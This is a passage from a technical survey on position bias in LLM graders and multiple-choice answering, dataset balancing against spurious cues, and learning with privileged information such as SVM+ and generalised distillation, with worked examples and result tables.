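Training data for language models often contains a position cue. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when writing multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to make B the correct answer, and Gemini models B or C. A model trained on such questions could beat chance by favouring those letters. When *SATA-BENCH* (2025) shuffled the options in its questions, all three models it tested did worse, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate of fully correct answers fell by 24 points. This suggests that the models had learned from data with fixed orders.

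Designers can shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question, or show a grader each pair of responses in both orders. In logic problems, they can shuffle only the premises that don't depend on one another, as *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) does. For example, "all wrens are birds" and "all birds have feathers" can be swapped, but a step in a proof has to come after the steps it relies on. Some orders are worth keeping because they help the model learn, as the reversed answers did in the path-star task.

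To see how swapping the order of two responses changes the probabilities, suppose a grader would choose response A over response B with probability 0.60 on merit alone, and that being shown first adds 0.10 to a response's probability of being chosen.

| Order | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| A first | 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 |
| B first | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Average | 0.60 |

The bias cancels because it is the same size in both orders. But suppose first place adds 0.10 to A and 0.30 to B, perhaps because B opens with a confident summary that colours the grader's reading of whatever comes next. The two readings are then 0.70 and 0.30. They average 0.50, and A's lead has vanished. If first place adds a to A's chances and b to B's, the average is

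0.60 + (a − b) / 2

so swapping gives the right answer only when a = b. The readings themselves don't reveal the error, because a grader with no preference and a constant bias of 0.20 would also produce 0.70 and 0.30. Researchers need outside evidence to tell the two graders apart, such as knowing which response is correct. Nor can the bias stay constant near the ends of the scale. A grader that prefers A with probability 0.95 can't reach 1.05 when A comes first, so it reads at most 1.00 and 0.85, which average 0.925.

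Bias varies from pair to pair. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that it is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, and *DIAL* (2026) notes that it also depends on the judge and the task. This variation doesn't distort the average for a single pair, as long as both responses gain equally from being shown first, but a correction estimated on one set of pairs may be wrong for another.

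### How large the bias is

Recent measurements of order bias vary widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 76.2% of pairs with Llama 3 8B, 44.4% with Qwen3 4B and 25.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The bias can strongly favour one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, choosing the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on 142 pairs, with almost no overall preference for either position.

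Answer order seems to matter much less to strong models taking an exam. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer choices in the American law-school admission test and found no systematic change in accuracy for any of eight models. Shuffling affected the frontier models' results on 0.5–6.2% of questions and the small models' results on 25–30%. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, so they were probably guessing rather than favouring a position.

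These results are compatible if order matters mainly when a model is unsure. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four models in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range there are too few errors for a bias to show. Finding no position bias on an exam where a model gets nearly every question right is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would judge two responses of similar quality.

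Keeping the options in a single order can also obscure why a model favours one of them. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose option D for 22 of 50 questions. D was also the last option, so the researchers could not tell whether the system favoured the letter or the position. They asked the questions again with the options permuted and took a vote, which corrected four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%.

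### Averaging the answers or retraining the model

A vote of this kind leaves the bias in the model's weights, and each extra order requires another run. Training on mixed orders is meant to change the weights so that one run is enough.

Khan and Logesh (2026) compared the two approaches in *Maya a1* using Laya, a small model that scores each option in a list instead of generating text. They gave it each of 951 questions with the options in several orders. They used a Latin square of orders for questions with up to five options and six random orders for questions with twelve.

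| Model | Questions whose answer changed with the order | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Laya as released | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Trained further, options in a fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Trained further, options shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Trained further, options shuffled, with a layout that hides position | 0.5% | 86.0% |

Voting across orders raised the released model's accuracy by only 0.6 points, to 69.7%, and took about four times as much computation. Most of the model's errors were the same in every order, so voting could not correct them.

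Most of the gain in stability came from the further training, not the shuffling. Khan and Logesh had spread the correct answers evenly over the positions in advance, so position alone did not predict the correct answer even in the fixed-order data. Shuffling also broke the link between positions and particular options, which a model can learn if, say, "billing" always comes first. The size of this extra benefit is uncertain, since repeated training runs gave overlapping rates of 7.2–9.6% with shuffling and 8.6–13.8% without. A closer test on the twelve-option questions, using 24 random orders per question, favours shuffling more clearly. The correct option's position still affected accuracy in the model trained on a fixed order, but had no detectable effect in the one trained with shuffling.

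Some position bias remained after shuffled training. When Khan and Logesh offered twelve options with identical descriptions, the released model gave the most favoured position 4.9 times the probability of the least favoured. The ratio was 2.2 after shuffled training and, oddly, 1.4 after fixed-order training. Some bias probably remained because most training questions had a clear answer, so a preference that matters only between equally good options would have added almost nothing to the training loss. The layout that hides position, instead of randomising it, brought the ratio down to 1.2. It starts every option at the same position number and stops the options from attending to one another.

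Showing a model both orders doesn't always help either. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to judge pairs of responses, in three versions:

| Training | Verdicts that changed when the order was swapped |
|---|---|
| Each pair in one random order | 36.7% |
| Each pair in both orders | 36.8% |
| Both orders, with reward only if both verdicts are right | 28.7% |

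The figures come from a benchmark of problems with checkable answers, on which the original Llama model changed 44.1% of its verdicts. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the first version scored 58.3% in one order and 57.6% in the other. The second version probably did no better because one random order per pair already makes position uninformative across thousands of pairs. But on a second, much smaller benchmark, training on both orders lowered the rate of changed verdicts from 32.9% to 27.7%.

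The third version's advantage makes sense given what a guess earns. Suppose a judge cannot tell which response is better. If it always picks the first one, it is right in exactly one of the two orders and earns half the reward on average. Tossing a coin earns the same, so ordinary reward doesn't discourage picking the first. When reward requires both verdicts to be right, always picking the first earns nothing, tossing a coin each time earns a quarter on average, and choosing the same response in both orders still earns half. A judge that does the last of these may be no more accurate, but its verdict no longer depends on the order.

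Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score one response at a time, which removes the order of the responses. At 8 billion parameters, it ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly on the first benchmark, whereas the third version in the table was right in both orders for 43.9%. Its weakness was that it gave tied scores to 9.4% of pairs. The prompt still contains other orderings, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that graders are also sensitive to the order of the possible scores and to the order of the criteria.

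### Balancing whole datasets

Shuffling options is easy because the designer decides where each one goes. Nobody assigns words to sentences that way, so researchers who want to make a word uninformative have to add, drop or rewrite examples.

Much of this work began with *natural language inference*, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone. The model got 69% right on SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, although the task should be close to impossible without the premise. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34%. The model beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried.

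*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traces the cue to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, such as inserting "not" to produce a contradiction. Newer datasets have similar faults. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options of legal exam questions without the questions, and some models still beat chance. Controlling for the order of the options made almost no difference, because the models relied on something in the wording of the correct one.

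Visual question answering had the same weakness. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, noted that in a popular dataset "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% without looking at the picture. The cue was the link between a question's wording and its answer, so making all answers equally common overall would not have helped. Goyal and colleagues instead balanced each question separately. Crowd workers saw a question with its picture and looked through 24 similar pictures for one that changed the answer.

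When Goyal and colleagues tested existing models on the balanced data, the best one's accuracy fell from 60% to 54%, and retraining it on the same amount of balanced data raised it only to 56%. For 22% of questions, workers found no suitable picture among the 24. Some of the imbalance reflected the world itself. Balancing a question about the colour of a banana, for instance, requires a picture of a banana that isn't yellow.

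In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had workers edit film reviews just enough to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. Words the workers left alone, such as the film's genre, then appeared once with each label, as in a counterbalanced experiment. One neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews but 55.7% on edited ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the edited ones. The researchers also had inference pairs edited in this way, and a model trained only on the hypotheses then did little better than guessing.

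The gains did not carry over well to other data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that training on edited pairs worked no better on new datasets than training on the same number of ordinary examples, and sometimes made models less robust. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) suggests this is because editors change only some of the features that matter, so a model can learn to rely on those and neglect the rest. For example, if every editor swaps "wonderful" for "awful" but leaves a complaint about the plot untouched, complaints about plots appear with both labels, and the model can learn to ignore them.

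*When More is Less* (2023) combined medical data from two hospitals and discarded cases until a disease was equally common in both, so that a model could not diagnose it by recognising the hospital. This often improved the results, but not always, partly because discarding cases left less data to learn from.

### Is every single-word correlation suspect?

Balancing requires a decision about which correlations to remove. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give the strictest answer. In a test of language understanding, they argue, no single word should carry any information about the label. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "far from" or be sarcastic. With two labels, their condition is

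P(y given word) = 0.5

for every word. Any departure from this counts as an artefact of how people collected the data.

They also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose someone draws from a balanced pool but discards a fifth of the negative reviews that contain "amazing". Out of every 100 reviews with the word, 50 positive and 40 negative ones remain, so the word now predicts a positive label 50/90 = 56% of the time. If the collector discards a fraction r, the figure is 1/(2 − r). Collecting more reviews doesn't change this percentage, but it strengthens the statistical evidence that the word and the label are correlated. After 100 occurrences the deviation from 50% is about one standard error, which could easily be chance, and after 10,000 it is about eleven.

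Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is not enough and that balancing everything is too much. Their argument rests on the *exclusive-or* function (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues are an example. If each corner has the same number of pictures, the counts per 1,000 are:

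| Height | Side | Stars | Moons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 0 | 250 |
| Top | Right | 250 | 0 |
| Bottom | Left | 250 | 0 |
| Bottom | Right | 0 | 250 |

A picture's vertical and horizontal positions together determine its label, and the network learned this shortcut. A designer who checked each cue separately would miss it, because half the pictures at the top are stars, as are half of those at the bottom, and the same holds for left and right.

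Scattering the shapes at random would have removed the shortcut even if nobody had noticed it. Apart from small chance correlations, random placement makes position independent of the label and of everything else in the picture, so position can't help predict the label, either alone or combined with other cues. Balancing existing data guarantees this only for the cues and combinations the designer has listed, and twenty yes-or-no cues have more than a million combinations (2²⁰).

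Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested single-word balancing on real text. They gave some training examples more weight than others to balance thousands of words at once. Models trained on the reweighted data remained biased on two of the three datasets. On one of these, a collection of paired questions from Quora, the bias remained even though the average imbalance per word had fallen from 0.154 to 0.047. The imbalance of two-word phrases grew on all three datasets and doubled on SNLI.

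A shortage of counterexamples may also be an explanation, besides hidden combinations. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other pairs. To balance the word across all three labels, each of those 13 pairs would have to count, on average, about 364 times as much as a contradiction. Repeating the same 13 pairs that heavily is a poor substitute for training on thousands of different ones.

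If single words are not enough, the obvious next step is to balance pairs of words too. Schwartz and Stanovsky show where that leads with a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the four pairs and then misread "not very good". But if a designer balances the pairs too, by adding each pair with the opposite label (such as "very good" labelled negative), the model has nothing left to learn. The combination of "not" and "good" has the same statistical pattern as the corner of the picture, but the corner was irrelevant to whether the shape was a star, while the combination gives the phrase its meaning.

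Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are knowledge that a model should learn. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift. A reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume this, but a model trained on a perfectly balanced dataset would not learn to. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they agree designers should try to remove.

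The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different aims. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews, and object only to treating it as evidence of understanding. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation. Both views support shuffling the options in a list, since an option's position has nothing to do with the answer.

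Words are the difficult cases, because statistics alone cannot determine which of their correlations with the label to remove. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, takes the sentence "the pizza was amazing" from a set of reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive label. The review stays positive if "movie" replaces "pizza", but not if "greasy" replaces "amazing". Only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to reverse among different reviewers. A word can also matter without correlating with the label, as "not" does in the four phrases above. Eisenstein concludes that designers need to know the subject to decide which correlations to remove. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that have no bearing on the label from those, like negation, that partly determine it.

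Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather add contexts such as negation and sarcasm to the training data than remove correlations from it. They gave a standard sentiment classifier a review whose writer reported, with great surprise, that a film had turned out differently than expected. It was unclear whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier labelled the review positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise". Balancing those words would weaken a cue that is usually right. Schwartz and Stanovsky would keep the cue and train the model to abstain or ask when the context leaves the answer open.

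## Showing extra information only to a teacher

A model can't learn anything useful from a cue that is withheld or randomised. Some designers would rather use the cue during training without letting the finished model depend on it. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) give the example of predicting, before an operation, how a patient will be three weeks after it. The records of earlier patients include complications during surgery and symptoms in the following weeks. Nobody has this information about a new patient, so an ordinary learning method leaves it out, but Vapnik's LUPI framework is meant to use it.

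In LUPI the training data are triplets (x, x*, y) instead of pairs (x, y). A teacher supplies x*, the *privileged information*, which takes the place of the cue c. The finished rule uses x alone. As in ordinary learning, the aim is to make as few errors as possible on new examples from the same source.

In a second example, x is the image of a biopsy, y is whether the tissue is cancerous, and x* is a pathologist's written report on the image. Surgeons sometimes need an answer during an operation, when there is no time to consult a pathologist, so the rule has to work from the image alone.

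Vapnik and Izmailov remark that a rule based on x* cannot beat the best possible rule based on x, because all the information in x* comes from x. This is true of the biopsy, since the pathologist writes the report by looking at the image, but not of the surgery, where a complication may be partly bad luck that no earlier record could reveal. The difference matters a good deal for whether a student can benefit from the teacher.

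### Why hard examples slow learning down

The case for LUPI begins with how many examples a learner needs. This depends partly on the capacity of the set of rules it chooses from. One measure of capacity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. Straight lines in a plane can divide three well-placed points in all eight ways, but can't divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

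Let h be the VC dimension and n the number of training examples. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the theory gives two bounds:

- If some rule in the set fits the training data perfectly, its error on new examples is at most of the order of h/n.
- If no rule does, the error of the best-fitting rule exceeds its training error by at most the order of √(h/n).

Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the gap by comparing 320 examples with 100,000. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so a learner at the fast rate needs only about 320 examples to get the guarantee that a learner at the slow rate gets from 100,000. The gap grows with the accuracy required. Bringing the bound down to ε takes about h/ε examples at the fast rate and h/ε² at the slow rate, so the slow learner needs 1/ε times as many. That factor is about 316 when ε is 0.3%, but only 10 when ε is 10%.

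To explain the gap, Vapnik and Izmailov turn to the *support vector machine* (SVM), which separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. Each label y is +1 or −1, and the machine gives each example a score, w·x + b. It tries to make y times the score at least 1. The *slack* ξ of an example is the amount by which it falls short:

ξ = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

A cancerous sample (y = +1) with a score of 0.4 has a slack of 0.6, which means that it is on the right side of the boundary but too close. With a score of −0.5 it would have a slack of 1.5 and be misclassified. When no boundary separates the classes, the SVM minimises

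½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the slacks)

where the first term favours a wide margin and C sets the price of slack. The machine now has to estimate n slacks as well as the weights, so it has more unknowns than examples. Vapnik and Izmailov guess that this is why learning slows down.

They support the guess by imagining an *oracle teacher*, who tells the student how much slack each training example has under the best rule in the set. The student then knows which examples even the best rule gets wrong, and doesn't bend the boundary to accommodate them. With this help the fast rate returns even though the classes overlap:

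error ≤ error of the best rule + order of h/n

### SVM+

No real teacher knows the slacks. But a pathologist can write a report that indicates which images are hard to classify, for instance by mentioning small clusters of abnormal cells of unclear origin. SVM+, Vapnik's extension of the SVM, learns two functions at once. One is the decision function w·x + b. The other is a *correcting function*, w*·x* + d, which estimates each example's slack from the privileged information. Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, give the problem in this form: minimise

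½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C × Σ (w*·xᵢ* + d)

subject, for every example i, to

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·xᵢ* + d)

w*·xᵢ* + d ≥ 0

The constant γ limits the complexity of the correcting function. An ordinary SVM with 1,000 examples can set each example's slack separately. If the pathologist's report is coded as ten numbers, SVM+ has to compute all 1,000 slacks from ten weights and a constant term. It can allow slack on an image only if the report marks that image as hard to classify. After training, designers discard the correcting function and keep the decision function.

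The bound for a real teacher is

error ≤ P(the correcting function permits an error) + order of (h + h*)/n

where h* is the VC dimension of the set of correcting functions. This resembles the oracle's bound, but here the first term also depends on the training data. Vapnik and Izmailov acknowledge that it normally approaches its best value only at the rate √(h*/n). A small h* still helps, because √(h*/n) is then smaller than √(h/n), but reaching the fast rate takes a well-chosen x* and well-chosen correcting functions. They offer no general proof that teachers can supply these, only the guess that "a really Intelligent Teacher can indeed do that".

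Pechyony and Vapnik did prove a fast rate for a simplified relative of SVM+, under stricter conditions. The most demanding condition requires a correcting function that reproduces the best rule's loss on every example that can occur. They also constructed a case, with only four possible inputs, in which the teacher provably helps. The best rule errs with probability 1/4 − 2ε and a rival with probability 1/4 + ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, the error rates are 23% and 26%, and because the two rules never err on the same input, they disagree 49% of the time. An ordinary learner needs many examples to find out which is better.

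The teacher's x* rearranges the four inputs so that a simple correcting function can match the best rule's errors exactly. Any correcting function that covers all of the rival's errors must be wrong at least half the time. When ε is 0.01 and the number of training examples, n, is between 12 and about 550, the guarantee tightens at a rate of 1/n with the teacher and 1/√n without.

The most important condition is that the teacher's rules come from a set with low capacity. Vapnik and Izmailov argue that pixels can depict anything, so rules about pixels have to come from a rich set, while a pathologist's vocabulary describes only how tumours develop, so a small set of rules is enough. They measure how much a teacher can pass on by the ratio of the two sets' capacities.

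They also propose a second mechanism, *knowledge transfer*, in which the student learns to predict useful features of x* from x and uses its predictions as extra inputs. They tested it on aerial video, training with both a low-resolution and a high-resolution camera to spot targets with the low-resolution one alone. With 192 training snapshots, the largest number they tried, the method closed almost 70% of the gap in error between the two cameras.

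### Generalised distillation

SVM+ works only for SVMs. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, extended the idea to any kind of model by combining it with *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Their method, *generalised distillation*, has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict y from x*.
2. Record the teacher's *soft label* s for each training example, which is its probability for each class.
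3. Train a student on x to match both the true labels and the soft labels.

The student minimises the average over the training examples of

(1 − λ) × loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ × loss(sᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it imitates the teacher. A second setting, the temperature T, divides the teacher's scores before they become probabilities. Scores of 2 for cancer and 0 for healthy give probabilities of 88% and 12% at T = 1, and of 62% and 38% at T = 4. Higher temperatures make small differences between examples easier for the student to pick up.

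Lopez-Paz and colleagues support the method with an argument about how fast each model learns from n training examples. The student alone learns at the rate 1/√n and the teacher at 1/n. If the student learns from the teacher at a rate 1/n^α, with α above 1/2, it can learn the true rule faster than it would alone, provided that the teacher's capacity is small and the available rules can represent what has to be learned. They don't prove that α exceeds 1/2, but they believe it usually does, because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label.

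Four simulations show when this works. Each used 200 training examples with 50 features, and a linear model as the student.

| What the teacher saw | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact distance from the true boundary, where the labels were noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The features without the noise that the student saw | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| Only the three features that mattered, the same three every time | 98% | 89% | 97% |
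| Only the three features that mattered, a different three each time | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the first simulation, the teacher learns from a single number, the distance, so 200 noisy labels are plenty. Its soft labels depend only on that distance, and 200 of them are more than enough for the student to learn 50 weights. In the second, the noise-free features give the teacher information that the student can't recover from the noisy ones. Even with unlimited data, the best rule based on the noisy features would be right only 75% of the time. The last simulation fails for a similar reason, because nothing in x indicates which three features matter for a given example.

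These results fit the distinction between the biopsy and the surgery. The teacher helped when its knowledge was a better way of reading x, and made no significant difference when its knowledge consisted of facts not in x.

### Rich privileged information

Pechyony and Vapnik's proof of the fast rate relied on a lemma that the joint capacity of the decision and correcting functions is the sum of their separate capacities. In *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, Sharoni and Sabato (2023) showed that the lemma is false. They studied a version of the method in which the correcting function flags training examples to ignore. The loss on an example is 1 if the student gets it wrong or the correcting function flags it, and 0 otherwise.

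Their counterexample needs only three training examples. Suppose that the decision functions can produce four patterns of errors on them, and that the correcting functions can produce four patterns of flags:

- Errors: 000, 001, 100, 110
- Flags: 000, 001, 010, 101

Neither set produces all four patterns on any two of the examples, so each has a VC dimension of 1. But combining an error pattern with a flag pattern gives all eight loss patterns. The pattern 111, for instance, comes from errors 110 and flags 001. The joint dimension is 3 instead of 2. Sharoni and Sabato prove a corrected upper limit of about 13.77 × (d + d* + 1), where d and d* are the two separate dimensions. This limit is roughly proportional to d + d*, so the fast rate still holds, with a worse constant.

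Sharoni and Sabato's second result is more of a problem for LUPI. Flagging an example counts as much as getting it wrong, so flags can't reduce the total of flags and errors on the training set. If the best ordinary rule makes 10 training errors, the flags and remaining errors of any privileged solution also add up to at least 10. Any improvement in the guarantee has to come from the terms that allow for chance variation, and these grow with d*. They show that the guarantee with a teacher can be better than the guarantee without one only if d* is at most about 2.25 times d.

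This excludes many of the cases in which designers would most like a teacher. A clinic might train a model with scans from an expensive machine and use it with scans from a cheap one, and the expensive scans would then be the richer source. The result confirms that low capacity is a real requirement, but it concerns worst-case guarantees for one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a teacher must fail in these cases. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that flagging outliers might still make training computationally easier.

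### Gains that disappear

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, reran several of the experiments that had seemed to support LUPI. They first repeated the simulation with exact distances, using more data:

| Training examples | Student alone | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
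| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

This result is consistent with a theory about the speed of learning, which predicts that the student without a teacher will eventually catch up. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had also written that teachers help most when data are scarce. But the table shows that the advantage can be short-lived, even when the teacher knows exactly how far each example lies from the boundary.

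The other reruns are harder to reconcile with the theory. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had trained a teacher on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and a student on versions shrunk to 7 by 7. With 300 or 500 training images, the teacher appeared to help. Provodin and colleagues found that the original training had stopped after 50 passes through the data, and that the benefit disappeared when they trained all the models for longer on the same images. The student without a teacher had therefore needed more training rather than more data. The original comparison also didn't count the teacher's own 50 passes.

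Provodin and colleagues then examined TRAM, a network with two output branches that is designed to absorb label noise. One branch sees x* and trains the layers both branches share, and the other makes the predictions when the network is used. TRAM did just as well in a synthetic test when they replaced x* with zeros, so its advantage there came from the two-branch design and not from the privileged information. They also noticed that in a robot-arm experiment from the distillation paper, the student improved as the teacher's labels approached zero, which is hard to explain as learning from the teacher.

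Finally, they tested both methods on four real datasets. For predicting purchases, the privileged information was clicks and additions to a shopping basket. For heart disease, it was details such as age and income, and for the other two tasks it was a subset of the recorded features. The first two rows give a ranking score from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), and the last two give accuracy in per cent.

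| Task | No teacher | Distillation | TRAM | The teacher itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The teacher did better on every task, so the privileged information was useful, but the students didn't benefit from it. The purchase data resemble the surgery example, because whether somebody will click on a product is largely new information that a student can't work out from what it sees before the click. The datasets were also large, with about 90,000 asteroids and about 900,000 medical records, so faster learning would have helped the students little.

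Distillation has no effect when teacher and student are both linear models fitted by least squares, the teacher sees x as well as x*, and there are no extra unlabelled examples. The student then learns exactly the weights it would have learned without a teacher. Fitting the teacher projects the labels onto everything that x and x* can express together, and fitting the student projects the result onto what x can express alone. The two projections together give the same answer as projecting the labels onto x directly. Provodin and colleagues calculate that distillation makes the student's estimates slightly noisier in this case, but their calculation drops a term of about the same size as the increase they report.

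This argument doesn't apply to a teacher that sees only x*, and the distillation experiment with exact distances used one. Provodin and colleagues define distillation with a teacher that sees both x and x*, which gives it more capacity than Vapnik's theory recommends. Their real-data results are therefore good evidence against common practice, but weaker evidence against the theory's low-capacity teacher. They acknowledge that they haven't shown knowledge transfer to be impossible.

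A more recent result favours LUPI. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (Ding and Akoglu, 2026) studies networks that read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Developers pretrain these networks on synthetic tables, so they know the process that generated each one. Ding and Akoglu showed the network a description of that process during pretraining and trained it to reconstruct the description from the table. They gradually replaced the true description with the network's reconstruction. The network learned faster and reached a lower final loss.

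In a preliminary test on detecting outliers, a network that used reconstructed information did about as well as one given the true information. This is close to the best case for LUPI, because the teacher's information is exact and a table of data reveals much about the process that produced it. Some of the extra inputs, such as the average of each column, are also still available when the network is in use, so part of the reported gain doesn't come from privileged information in Vapnik's sense. Ding and Akoglu observe that LUPI theory includes no method for constructing good privileged information, so designers have to find it by trial and error.

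### Valuing the information before training

It would help to know in advance whether a given x* is worth using. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (September 2026) propose a measure of this in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*. They object that earlier guarantees each depend on a particular learning method. Most of those guarantees also concern how many examples or how much computation learning takes. In *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026), for instance, a quantum computer calculates x* from x for the training examples only, so x* adds no facts but may save the student a calculation that is hard for an ordinary computer.

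Bokov and colleagues separate two questions. The *potential* of x* is how much better a learner would do if it always had x*, in use as well as in training. Its *realisation* is how much of that advantage remains once x* is gone. PAC-Bayesian theory, on which they build, bounds the error of a learner that spreads its belief over many rules instead of choosing one. The learner starts with prior weights and then multiplies each rule's weight by exp(−λr), where r is the rule's training error and λ sets how strongly errors count. (This λ is unrelated to the one in distillation.) The average of exp(−λr) under the prior weights, written Z, measures how well the rules fit the data before any training. Their measure of potential is

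ΔZ = log Z* − log Z

where Z* is the same average for rules that can also use x*.

Suppose there are ten training examples and λ is 10, so that each error multiplies a rule's weight by 1/e. Two rules have equal prior weight. Rule A makes two errors without x* and none with it, and rule B makes three either way.

- Z = (e⁻² + e⁻³) / 2 ≈ 0.093
- Z* = (1 + e⁻³) / 2 ≈ 0.525
- ΔZ = log(0.525 / 0.093) ≈ 1.7

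A positive ΔZ means that the guarantee is tighter for the learner that always has x* than for the one that never does. Designers can estimate ΔZ from the training data and the prior, without fitting either learner.

Two experiments suggest that ΔZ is informative in practice, even with loss functions that the theorems don't cover. In the first, the task was to estimate two overlapping clusters from only eight points, and x* was the cluster that each point came from. Across different degrees of overlap, ΔZ had a correlation of 0.911 with the improvement on test data. In the second, a classifier learned a circular boundary from 50 points with unreliable labels near the edge, and x* was a noisy measurement of each point's distance from the edge. As Bokov and colleagues made this measurement noisier, ΔZ and the gain in accuracy fell to zero together.

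The analysis is less useful for realisation, where the students of Provodin and colleagues failed. Bokov and colleagues give a condition under which a student that has lost x* would still have a better guarantee than one that never had it. In the simplest case, ΔZ must exceed λ times the rise in training error when x* is taken away. In the illustration, λ times that rise is about 1.9 and ΔZ is only 1.7, so the condition fails. It always will, because their first lemma shows that the learner trained without x* already has the best possible guarantee, for the same prior and λ, among all learners whose final rules use x alone. These include any student trained with x*. Such a student's actual error may still be lower, as it was in both experiments. Designers may therefore be able to use ΔZ to reject useless privileged information, but not to guarantee that a student will benefit. ΔZ is also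 hard to compute for large models.

### Two rules that fit equally well

All of these results concern how soon a student reaches a low error rate on examples from the same source as its training data. They don't show which of two equally accurate computations it learns. In the stars and moons example, the shape rule and the position rule both classify every training picture correctly. An oracle teacher could report zero slack for every picture under either rule, which gives the student no reason to prefer shape. The fast rate doesn't require a teacher here, since some rule already fits perfectly. The condition that Sharoni and Sabato found sufficient for a better guarantee also never holds in this case.

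The choice of x* can still influence what the student learns. In Pechyony and Vapnik's four-input example, the two rules become equally accurate as ε shrinks to zero, although they disagree on half of all inputs. The method still prefers the rule whose errors the correcting function can match. A teacher who arranged x* differently could make the method prefer the other rule, and either rule would satisfy the error bound. But this influence depends on the rules' errors, so it disappears when both rules are perfect on the training data.

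Soft labels can give the student a little more information. Suppose that half the drawings are smudged, and that a teacher who sees only the drawn shapes gives clear stars a probability of 90% and smudged stars 70%, with moons treated in the same way. Position can't predict which drawings are smudged, so a student that relies on position can do no better than 80% for all of them. This adds about 0.047 bits per picture to its loss, or 47 bits over 1,000 pictures. According to the compression account of Marty and colleagues, an ideal learner would switch to shape only if the shape rule took less than 47 bits more to describe than the position rule. The limit was 286 bits when position was wrong in 5% of the pictures. Matching a good teacher's probabilities therefore gives the student only a weak reason to use the intended computation.

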